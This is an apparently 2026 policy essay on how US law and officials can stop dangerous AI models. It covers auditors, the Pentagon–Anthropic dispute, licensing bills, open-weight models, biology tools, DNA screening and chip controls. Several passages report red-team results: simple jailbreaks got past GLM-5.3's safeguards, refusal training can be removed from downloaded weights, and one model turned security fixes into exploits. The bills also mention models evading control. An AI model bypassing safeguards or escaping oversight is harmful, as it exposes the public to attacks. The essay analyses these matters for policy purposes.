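Customers who couldn't get GPT-5.6 might be able to sue under the First Amendment. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. One distributor stopped selling the books, and the publishers, rather than the distributor, sued. The Court did not accept the claim that the commission was only giving advice. GPT-5.6 customers would have to persuade a court that a model's output is speech, and that officials had threatened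 OpenAI rather than merely made a request.

### Auditors by the end of December

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, and one headline describes its commitments as "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

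The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that by 31 December each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Missing the deadline carries no penalty. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that control standards and board reviews are due in January.

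The order of these dates is a little odd, since the companies will hire auditors before agreeing on the standards for controls. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against published accounting rules, so two competent auditors should reach similar conclusions. Without comparable rules for AI, a company could choose the auditor whose idea of adequate safety was easiest to satisfy.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would probably gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do this work. The question is still fair, because companies will hire their own auditors, and an auditor who finds too many faults may not be hired again.

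Under a voluntary accord, a company can release a model even after a bad report from a strict auditor, and the government's main way to stop it quickly would be another export letter. An audit could still give the government better evidence than a disputed report from a competitor or investor, and might have settled the argument over Fable in a few days.

### When a developer refuses the government

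The government is also a customer, and in early 2026 it had the opposite argument with Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

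Anthropic has a reasonable claim to set limits, because a developer knows where its model is unreliable and a company may normally decline work it considers wrong. The Pentagon replies, with good reason, that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military operates, not a supplier's terms of service. A commander also can't depend on software that its maker might change or switch off during an operation.

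That would justify buying from another supplier. The designation goes further because it labels the company a security threat, and the company can then lose business with other military contractors as well as the Pentagon. Losing one customer is an ordinary commercial risk, but a developer that expects to be labeled a threat may stop setting limits at all.

The courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

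The majority's reasoning could apply to any company that keeps control of its model, since OpenAI and Google can change theirs too. The Pentagon could answer that only Anthropic had shown it might use that control to restrict the military. But then Anthropic would be a risk in large part because of its stated views, which is close to what the California court objected to.

The dispute also affected how people saw the export controls. When the Commerce Department cut off Fable in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated, writing that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes a fear that officials could use safety tools to discipline companies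 that don't comply. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that officials were worried about hacking and not only about Anthropic, although it was not an order like the one Anthropic received.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling against the company still stood in mid-November.

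## What would a licensing law for advanced models look like?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he wanted a new agency to license the most capable AI models, including OpenAI's, and to be able to revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. Congress never created the agency, but by early December 2026 its members had proposed three serious bills that would let the government stop a dangerous model. One of them would require approval before an advanced model's release.

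### The argument of 2023

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan answered such calls in a June 2023 essay, arguing that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They expected training to become so cheap that the law would work only if governments monitored computers everywhere, and they thought criminals would ignore it anyway. They also expected a few licensed companies to dominate the market, leaving many products with those companies' flaws. They preferred to strengthen the likely targets of attacks.

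In July Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, made a fuller case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that safeguards often fail once a model is in use, and that models spread quickly. They wanted the government to set standards and make developers register and report. They described requiring a licence to release or even train a model as one way to enforce the standards.

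Some of the premises have since changed. The danger was mostly hypothetical in 2023, but OpenAI now gives two of the models it sells a "Critical" rating for hacking. Training a leading model still costs so much that few companies do it, and a regulator can find them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number at roughly five. Kapoor and Narayanan were more accurate about older abilities, which do spread. Anthropic says Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could do the task that led the government to cut off Fable.

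The alternative to a licensing law is also different now, because the leading American companies already wait for the administration's agreement.

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government went from interest in safety to opposing states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Altman told senators in May 2025 that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* proposed a federal testing programme, partly to give Congress evidence for later rules. The 2026 bills would go further by letting officials act on the evidence.

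### Approval, inspectors or verifiers

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so it comes closest to what Altman asked for in 2023. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

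Independent verification organisations would do the testing under MONITOR. These are private bodies, licensed by the government, that assess whether a developer manages its risks adequately. Schiff had already called for something similar in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), where he favoured putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft soon after. Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended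 actions that their models took against third parties, such as breaking into another company's network.

SAFE AI would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast a company's models improve or how many resources go into them. CAISI could require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. If AI systems are designing their successors, an examiner may still be testing one model after the company has moved on to a much stronger one. A limit on computing power would be fairly easy to check, but a limit on the growth of "capabilities" would need an agreed way to measure them and could delay a better AI doctor.

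Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would burden developers the least of the three. It would rely on licensed verifiers but set no binding federal safety standards. Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the original with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing a longer discussion draft. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

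The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It counts revenue and spending over the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
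| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly outside audit; register |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

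Fines for breaking most of these rules could reach $1 million per violation per day. A company that has just become very large takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would take about 22% of its revenue for as long as the violation lasted. A company ten times as big would lose about 2%, and might accept that to avoid delaying a launch. SAFE AI would also impose civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

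Under the July text of FRONTIER, a developer could release a model without waiting for approval. The Commerce Secretary could then suspend it by finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Broadly, that means a risk that one incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. The Secretary could use this power against developers in every tier.

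### What the verifier has to decide

A FRONTIER verifier would judge whether a developer's safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, considering the likelihood and size of each. As with the hypothetical AI biologist, the judgment would often depend on an attacker's chance of success without the model, which nobody knows. Two honest verifiers could therefore disagree about the same model, and the developer would have good reason to hire the one who assumed the smaller chance.

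The July text does deal with another weakness in such comparisons. Information counts as public only if people can find it in a source other than a general-purpose model, so a developer may not discount it just because a rival's chatbot already gives it out. This should stop a series of models from each adding a little danger while looking harmless beside the one before. But another clause covers only help with weapons that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a rival's model is publicly available.

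The definition covers help with weapons, models that evade control, and cyberattacks or acts resembling serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It covers little bad advice. If a faulty update made an AI doctor miss 60 strokes and the patients died, the deaths probably wouldn't count, even though they exceeded the threshold of 50. FRONTIER would leave that problem to medical law. Even the July version, which would have overridden some state AI laws, kept state rules on how people use AI, so Illinois's therapy ban would probably have stayed in force.

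The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. Its main targets were laws in California, New York and Illinois. A national company can fairly complain about answering the same question for several regulators. But if Congress overrides the state laws and then neglects the federal one, nobody can fill the gap. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the longer draft behind FRONTIER the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

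None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling". A developer could therefore satisfy federal officials and still face a stricter rule in California.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked senators for mandatory government standards, mandatory independent evaluations and protection for state laws. SAFE AI appears to meet all three demands. FRONTIER falls short on the standards. Officials would set minimum requirements for safety plans, but developers would still choose their own risk thresholds.

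### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

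Under the draft, the government would have to prove to a court that a model is dangerous before blocking it. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. This objection is serious because evidence about a new model is often incomplete when stopping it would do the most good.

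A court hearing would also have protected Anthropic in June, because officials would have struggled to show that Fable put 50 lives at imminent risk if eight other models could do the same task. Anthropic benefits from such a rule, but so would any developer whose product officials misjudged. The government's present power to stop models rests on a doubtful reading of export law, and a narrow power may be more useful than a broad one if courts would uphold only the narrow one. The government could still issue a short emergency order and have a judge review it afterward, which would protect the developer without leaving the public exposed in the meantime.

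After safety advocates attacked the draft, Anthropic said the wording that would override some state laws was imprecise and promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A September draft from Senate negotiators would also have overridden state laws, but it would have let the federal government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

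| Proposal | Who evaluates | When the government can stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release, by refusing approval | Survive |
| SAFE AI draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Before release, if it seems unacceptably dangerous; in an emergency | Survive |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | Overridden in part in July; survive in the revised bill |
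| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | After proving an imminent risk of major harm to a court | Overridden in part, with a revision promised |

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The bill would also ban systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

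Banning such a system would probably mean giving up the best available expert in nearly every field, including medicine, law and chemistry. The ban's supporters think no medical benefit could justify building something that humans might be unable to control. If they are right, a licence is the wrong tool, because the danger would begin in the laboratory and no examiner could be sure of passing only the safe systems.

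The bill needs precursors because nobody can test for superintelligence before it exists. But a precursor general enough to give early warning may already describe ordinary products. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. It also reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. SAFE AI could achieve something similar through CAISI's power to set rules on human oversight, which officials could later relax without asking Congress to repeal a ban.

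### A small company with a dangerous tool

Suppose a company with 12 employees and $8 million a year in sales trains a model on the genomes of viruses. It sells the model to laboratories that design viruses to carry genes into patients' cells. The model turns out to be equally good at helping a virus escape the immunity people get from vaccines. Training took 10²⁴ operations, about as many as the protein model ESM3 needed in 2024.

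The July text of FRONTIER would not apply to this company, because its training run was a hundred times too small. The bill also covers only models that a developer trains on broad data and designs for a wide range of tasks, so it would exclude a virus specialist of any size. Even if the company's model met both conditions, the company's revenue and spending would keep it out of the tiers that require a safety plan or a verifier. The Secretary couldn't use an emergency order against the model either, because those orders apply only to frontier models.

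SAFE AI and MONITOR are also aimed at the most advanced models, so they may well leave the same gap.

The July text might cover the company if the company had instead adapted somebody else's frontier model, because the bill counts the operations in the original training as well as those in the adaptation. Two small companies could therefore sell equally dangerous tools, and only the one that started from a general-purpose model would have to report an accident.

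A well-funded start-up could also avoid most of the duties. If it spent $9 billion on training over three years but earned only $40 million because it had hardly begun to sell, it would stay in the bottom tier. A developer counts as large only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. Having few customers would not make the start-up's model any safer, and thieves might still steal it.

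The thresholds would probably miss more models over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. Under the July text, officials must consider such progress but can only raise the thresholds, not lower them.

A size test is still useful because a company can tell from its own records whether the law applies, and a start-up making a harmless chatbot doesn't have to hire lawyers. A better law would keep the size test for general-purpose models and add a separate test for a few kinds of tool, whatever their maker's size. The second test could cover models that a developer trains or sells to modify dangerous human viruses. Keeping it that narrow would exempt most protein research and make the rule easier to defend under the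 First Amendment.

The test would have to be affordable too. The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, nearly a quarter of this company's annual sales. A government laboratory could first run a quick computer-based test and pay for a slower study only if the tool scored high. The law should also apply when a university gives such a tool away, since a free tool is as useful to an attacker as one that is sold.

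### Would the large companies benefit?

Kapoor and Narayanan feared that licensing would protect companies that were already large. FRONTIER's tiers mostly avoid this, because only companies with billions in revenue must pay for a verifier. But the same thresholds create the gap for small makers of dangerous tools, so if Congress raised them to help start-ups, the law would miss more of the danger. MONITOR's approval rule could be harder on newcomers, who may have nothing to sell while they wait for approval, whereas Google can keep selling its previous model.

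Large developers could also gain too much influence over their verifiers. There are only about five leading developers, so a verifier that loses one as a client for being strict may lose a fifth of its possible customers. FRONTIER would require verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, report every year on whether they were still independent. Officials would also have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it.

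That last rule gives a verifier a strong reason to report problems. But a bad approval may not be discovered for years, while an angry developer can switch verifiers at once. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, expects competition among them to produce bodies "accountable for real-world outcomes", as quoted by Capitol Releases. Competition would help if developers wanted strict tests, but some will want easy ones. Officials could assign a verifier to each developer and collect the fee themselves. Verifiers could still compete on the quality of their methods.

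SAFE AI's government evaluators wouldn't depend on developers for business, but they would still work among the people they inspect, and some may hope for a better-paid job at one of those companies later. A waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had inspected would reduce the temptation to be lenient, though it might also put off good applicants. North Carolina's dentists showed the risk of letting an industry's members police it, but an independent office would not be much better if it couldn't attract qualified staff.

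### Enough examiners

Suppose that five developers each release six new versions a year, and that one team of examiners can assess eight versions a year. The regulator needs four teams to assess all 30. If it has only two, 14 versions will go untested. An approval rule would keep those 14 off the market however safe they are, while a rule like FRONTIER's, which doesn't require approval, would let developers sell them before the verifier assesses them.

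In its comments on OpenAI's plan for regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that a testing requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The institute also thinks that, with so few developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. This argument favours SAFE AI, provided Congress pays for enough evaluators.

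Private verifiers may find it easier to match the salaries AI companies offer, but officials would need much of the same expertise to supervise the verifiers. FRONTIER's Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to judge whether every part of a verifier's plan was adequate, and revoke its licence when technology made its methods obsolete. Even if expert panels advised on this, someone in the government would have to understand their advice.

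Most of SAFE AI would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. The first assessments under FRONTIER could also be about 18 months away, because the July text gives officials 180 days to write the rules for verifiers and then gives developers a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about fourteenfold in that time. Both bills would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model in the meantime, and under SAFE AI that power would begin almost immediately.

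### Political abuse

If the government can block a model, a president could use that power against a company he disliked. FRONTIER has the most detailed protections against this. The Secretary would have to explain each order, state what would end it, and send it to Congress. The Secretary would then have to justify the order at a hearing, after which the developer could challenge it in a federal court in Washington. Jacobs's office promises that SAFE AI would also provide "due process."

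These protections would have improved on Fable's shutdown, since Anthropic would at least have known what it had to fix. But they might not have shortened the shutdown, which lasted 18 days. A provisional order could last 45 days, and the Secretary could issue one on a preliminary judgment, without warning if the danger seemed too urgent to wait.

The July text would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could avoid this limit by giving another reason, such as the danger of foreign access, in a new export letter. To close the loophole, Congress would have to require the same evidence and court review whenever officials used export law to take a model off the American market.

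Requiring approval before release creates a different danger, because an official can harm a company just by not answering its application. The law therefore needs a deadline for decisions. As with the Cicero Institute's bill for AI doctors, if the deadline is missed, a court order forcing a decision would be safer than an automatic licence.

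## Can limits hold when models can be downloaded?

Congress could let officials stop a company from releasing a model, but nobody can take back a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses the power to close the accounts of people who misuse the model, tighten its filters or withdraw it. The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

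Some downloadable models have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested its successor, released in August 2026, and used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is consistent with SaferAI's.

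### Three to seven months behind

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap against Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model on public sale to reach the same score on an index of benchmarks. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

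The lag is longer for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model in October, with a score closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

Open models can lag much further on a single skill. When the US standards agency NIST tested whether models could write the most serious kind of exploit, one that lets an attacker take over the target, Kimi K3 failed all 41 times, while the best models succeeded 20 times on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned partly from Claude's answers, and that Anthropic's filters had kept advanced hacking out of those answers. If so, filters on closed models also slow down open ones. But the protection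 didn't last, because GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits a few weeks later.

The measured lag also depends on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, found open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. The lag may also grow if open-model developers run short of money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will have trouble raising funds, and that this will affect their models three to nine months later.

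Anyone who downloads a model still needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each took up only half a byte, the model would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, which is about the combined memory of 18 data centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most attackers would have to rent those chips, which gives the company renting them out a chance to ask questions. This obstacle is temporary too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match the best models from at most a year earlier.

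### What the head start buys

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and four months later anybody could download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues regard as similarly capable of building complete attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concludes that arguing over who gets the closed model has become pointless. That would be right if the aim were to keep the ability from attackers forever, but a more realistic aim is to fix as many vulnerabilities as possible before they get it.

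If defenders fix a share *r* of the remaining flaws each month, a head start of *L* months lets them fix a share 1 − (1 − *r*)^*L* of the original flaws before attackers get a comparable model.

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Fixed after 3 months | Fixed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 13% |
| 10% | 27% | 52% |
| 20% | 49% | 79% |

With a three-month head start, raising the repair rate from 10% to 20% a month helps almost as much as extending the head start to seven months. The restriction achieves very little for an organisation with a repair rate of 2% a month. Governments can more easily influence the repair rate, for example by paying for engineers at hospitals, than the date when a company in Beijing publishes its next model.

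Users also need to receive the repair before attackers can learn from it. In Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but hadn't yet delivered to users. It worked out what each fix was for and built attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords. Open-source projects normally publish changes as they make them, but they may have to hold back security fixes until the update is ready, even though fewer outsiders could then check the fixes.

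The months help less in biology, because few defences that would protect a whole population are ready within half a year. A government could use the time to make DNA sellers check their orders, but only if it had already drafted most of the law.

### Biology models cost much less

Specialised biology models need a separate answer, because many more organisations can afford to train them. Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and can generate new genetic sequences. Training it took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. A leading chip of the time could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which training might use 40%, so the run would take about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 700 chips running for twelve weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $2.8 million. Failed experiments and salaries would add to the cost,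 but a university could still afford it, whereas a leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most AI tools for biology are open and lack safeguards. Epoch AI surveyed 375 biology models in a study published in January 2025 and found safeguards on about 3%. Later that year, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools for their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. They put 13 in the group most urgently needing attention, and eight of those were fully open.

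The low number of safeguards makes the danger look somewhat greater than it is, because many biology models do things like predict how a protein folds and would help an attacker very little. An attacker would also need a laboratory. At a 2025 meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), several experts thought that chatbots let more people attempt dangerous biology, while design tools increase what the most skilled can achieve. But the two groups of users are merging. Biologists now report using language models almost as much as specialised tools, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and a language model can operate a design tool for somebody who doesn't know how.

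Evo 2's developers published the weights but left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. This is a better safeguard than training a model to refuse requests, because the model never learned the information it would have to withhold. But researchers later restored part of the missing ability by training the model further.

For general-purpose models, the best test so far is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere. They filtered material related to biological threats out of the training text, then trained models from scratch on the rest. The models did about as well on other subjects as models trained on unfiltered text, and they resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody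 put it in the question, so filtering won't stop an attacker who already has the right documents. The models were also small, with under 7 billion parameters, and a much larger one might piece together the missing material.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tried the same approach with hacking, removing security-related data from two stages of training before it published the model. Removing the data left most of the ability in place. On Moonshot's own test of writing exploits for recently disclosed flaws, the published version solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the data. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and a model without them would be hard to sell. Virology depends more on particular facts, so it is easier to remove.

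### Rules that still reach the seller

Open weights hardly weaken the rules against bad advice. Illinois can fine a company for offering AI therapy whether its software runs on an open model such as Kimi or a closed one such as GPT-6, and the Federal Trade Commission can stop false advertising either way. Incompetent software does widespread harm only if many people use it, and a product with many users usually has a company behind it that regulators can find and fine. Professionals also remain liable, so a lawyer who signs a bad contract drafted with an open model such as Harvey Tenet is as responsible as one who used a closed model.

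Downloadable models leave two gaps in these limits. First, an injured client may be able to sue Harvey but would have trouble collecting from Moonshot in China, so the law has to make the local seller liable for faults it didn't introduce. Second, people who run a downloaded model for themselves have no seller, so Illinois law doesn't protect someone who sets up a free model as a therapist at home, though few people will do that when ChatGPT is easier to use.

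None of this stops deliberate misuse. A single person with the file is enough for that, and a would-be poisoner isn't advertising anything.

### Checking DNA orders

A design for a virus is harmless until somebody makes the virus, and most people who want a long piece of DNA order it from a company. Before filling the order, the company can compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks don't depend on which model the customer used, or whether they used one at all. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists lists stronger DNA screening among its main policy options.

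Screening also has weaknesses. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software no longer recognised them. The software's makers then updated it to catch about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work. The American requirements that the federation describes are tied to government research funding, so they don't cover a company that spends its own money. A single seller that ships abroad without checking its orders also makes every other seller's checks much less useful.

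If screening fails, detecting an attack early could still save lives. But BioWatch, an American programme that samples city air for dangerous germs, has struggled with false alarms from microbes that occur naturally. Screening orders is much cheaper than monitoring the air, and it happens before anyone has made the virus.

### Controlling the chips

Computing chips are easier to control than software because nobody can copy them. A few companies dominate the supply chain, including Nvidia in design and TSMC in manufacturing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several controls that manufacturers could build into chips. A chip could report its location, which would expose smuggling. It could record how much computing a training run used. It could also stop working without a valid cryptographic licence, so that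 a government could cut off an owner who broke the rules.

The same team warns that a hostile state could take the chips apart and tamper with them, and that a chip that reports on its owner could leak trade secrets or help a government spy on people. The team adds that new chips take years to design and sell, while the old ones keep working.

Such controls would mainly affect who can train the next leading model. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The controls would do much less to limit a model that is already public, because running or adapting a model takes far fewer chips than training it. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as stating that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training. A licence requirement for large pre-training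 runs wouldn't have applied to that work. Because public models can be adapted in this way, a regulator who allows the release of a fairly safe model is also allowing the release of the starting point for a more dangerous one.

Biology models escape almost entirely. A rule aimed at clusters of 100,000 chips won't notice 700.

### Should developers publish weights at all?

The case for open release is strong for most kinds of AI expert. Competition from open models cuts prices. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated 28 cents for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Researchers who have the weights can also look for faults without asking the developer's permission, and some safety research is impossible without the weights.

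Open models offer poorer countries more than lower prices. A clinic in Nairobi could run one on its own computers, keep patients' records there, and continue using it if the developer changed its terms or the developer's government decided to block access. When Washington's order took Fable offline for 18 days in June, customers abroad had no say. No official or company could have shut off Kimi for people running their own copies.

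Closed developers see it differently. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, warned that the result could be "full AI communism" if open models took over. He presumably worries that nobody will pay to train models that rivals can give away. If that happened, progress would slow, but customers could keep the models they already had.

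The safety objection is much stronger, but it applies to only a few fields. In the middle case of the earlier example, the AI biologist saved 2,500 lives a year with a filter, but without one it caused 1,000 more deaths a year than it prevented. Publishing the weights permanently removes the filter. However, the benefits of openness mostly don't depend on the dangerous capabilities. The Nairobi clinic, for example, needs a model that recognises meningitis, not one that redesigns viruses. A developer could therefore publish a model trained without the virology and keep the full version on its own computers for vetted scientists.

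Restricting access would also make a Nigerian virologist studying Lassa fever depend on a foreign company's approval. Anthropic has already limited some of its best models to American organisations. An international body that vetted scientists on the same terms everywhere would make the restriction easier to accept.

The arguments are more evenly balanced for hacking. Moonshot points out that open models help defenders, including teams checking code that nobody has reviewed in years. It also says that it doesn't want open weights to push hacking ability beyond what is already on sale, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The principle is sensible, but three months is a short time for a hospital to improve its defenses, and Moonshot made the comparison on its own private test.

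### One country's rules

If the US government had forbidden Amazon to publish Ergo on 1 December, the ban would have kept very little from attackers, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been available for almost a month and scored higher on Raschka's index. An American ban on using Chinese models would hurt Harvey, which regulators can easily find, but criminals would ignore it. A country's rules on publishing weights matter only when that country has the best model of the kind in question, as the United States might with a new biology model.

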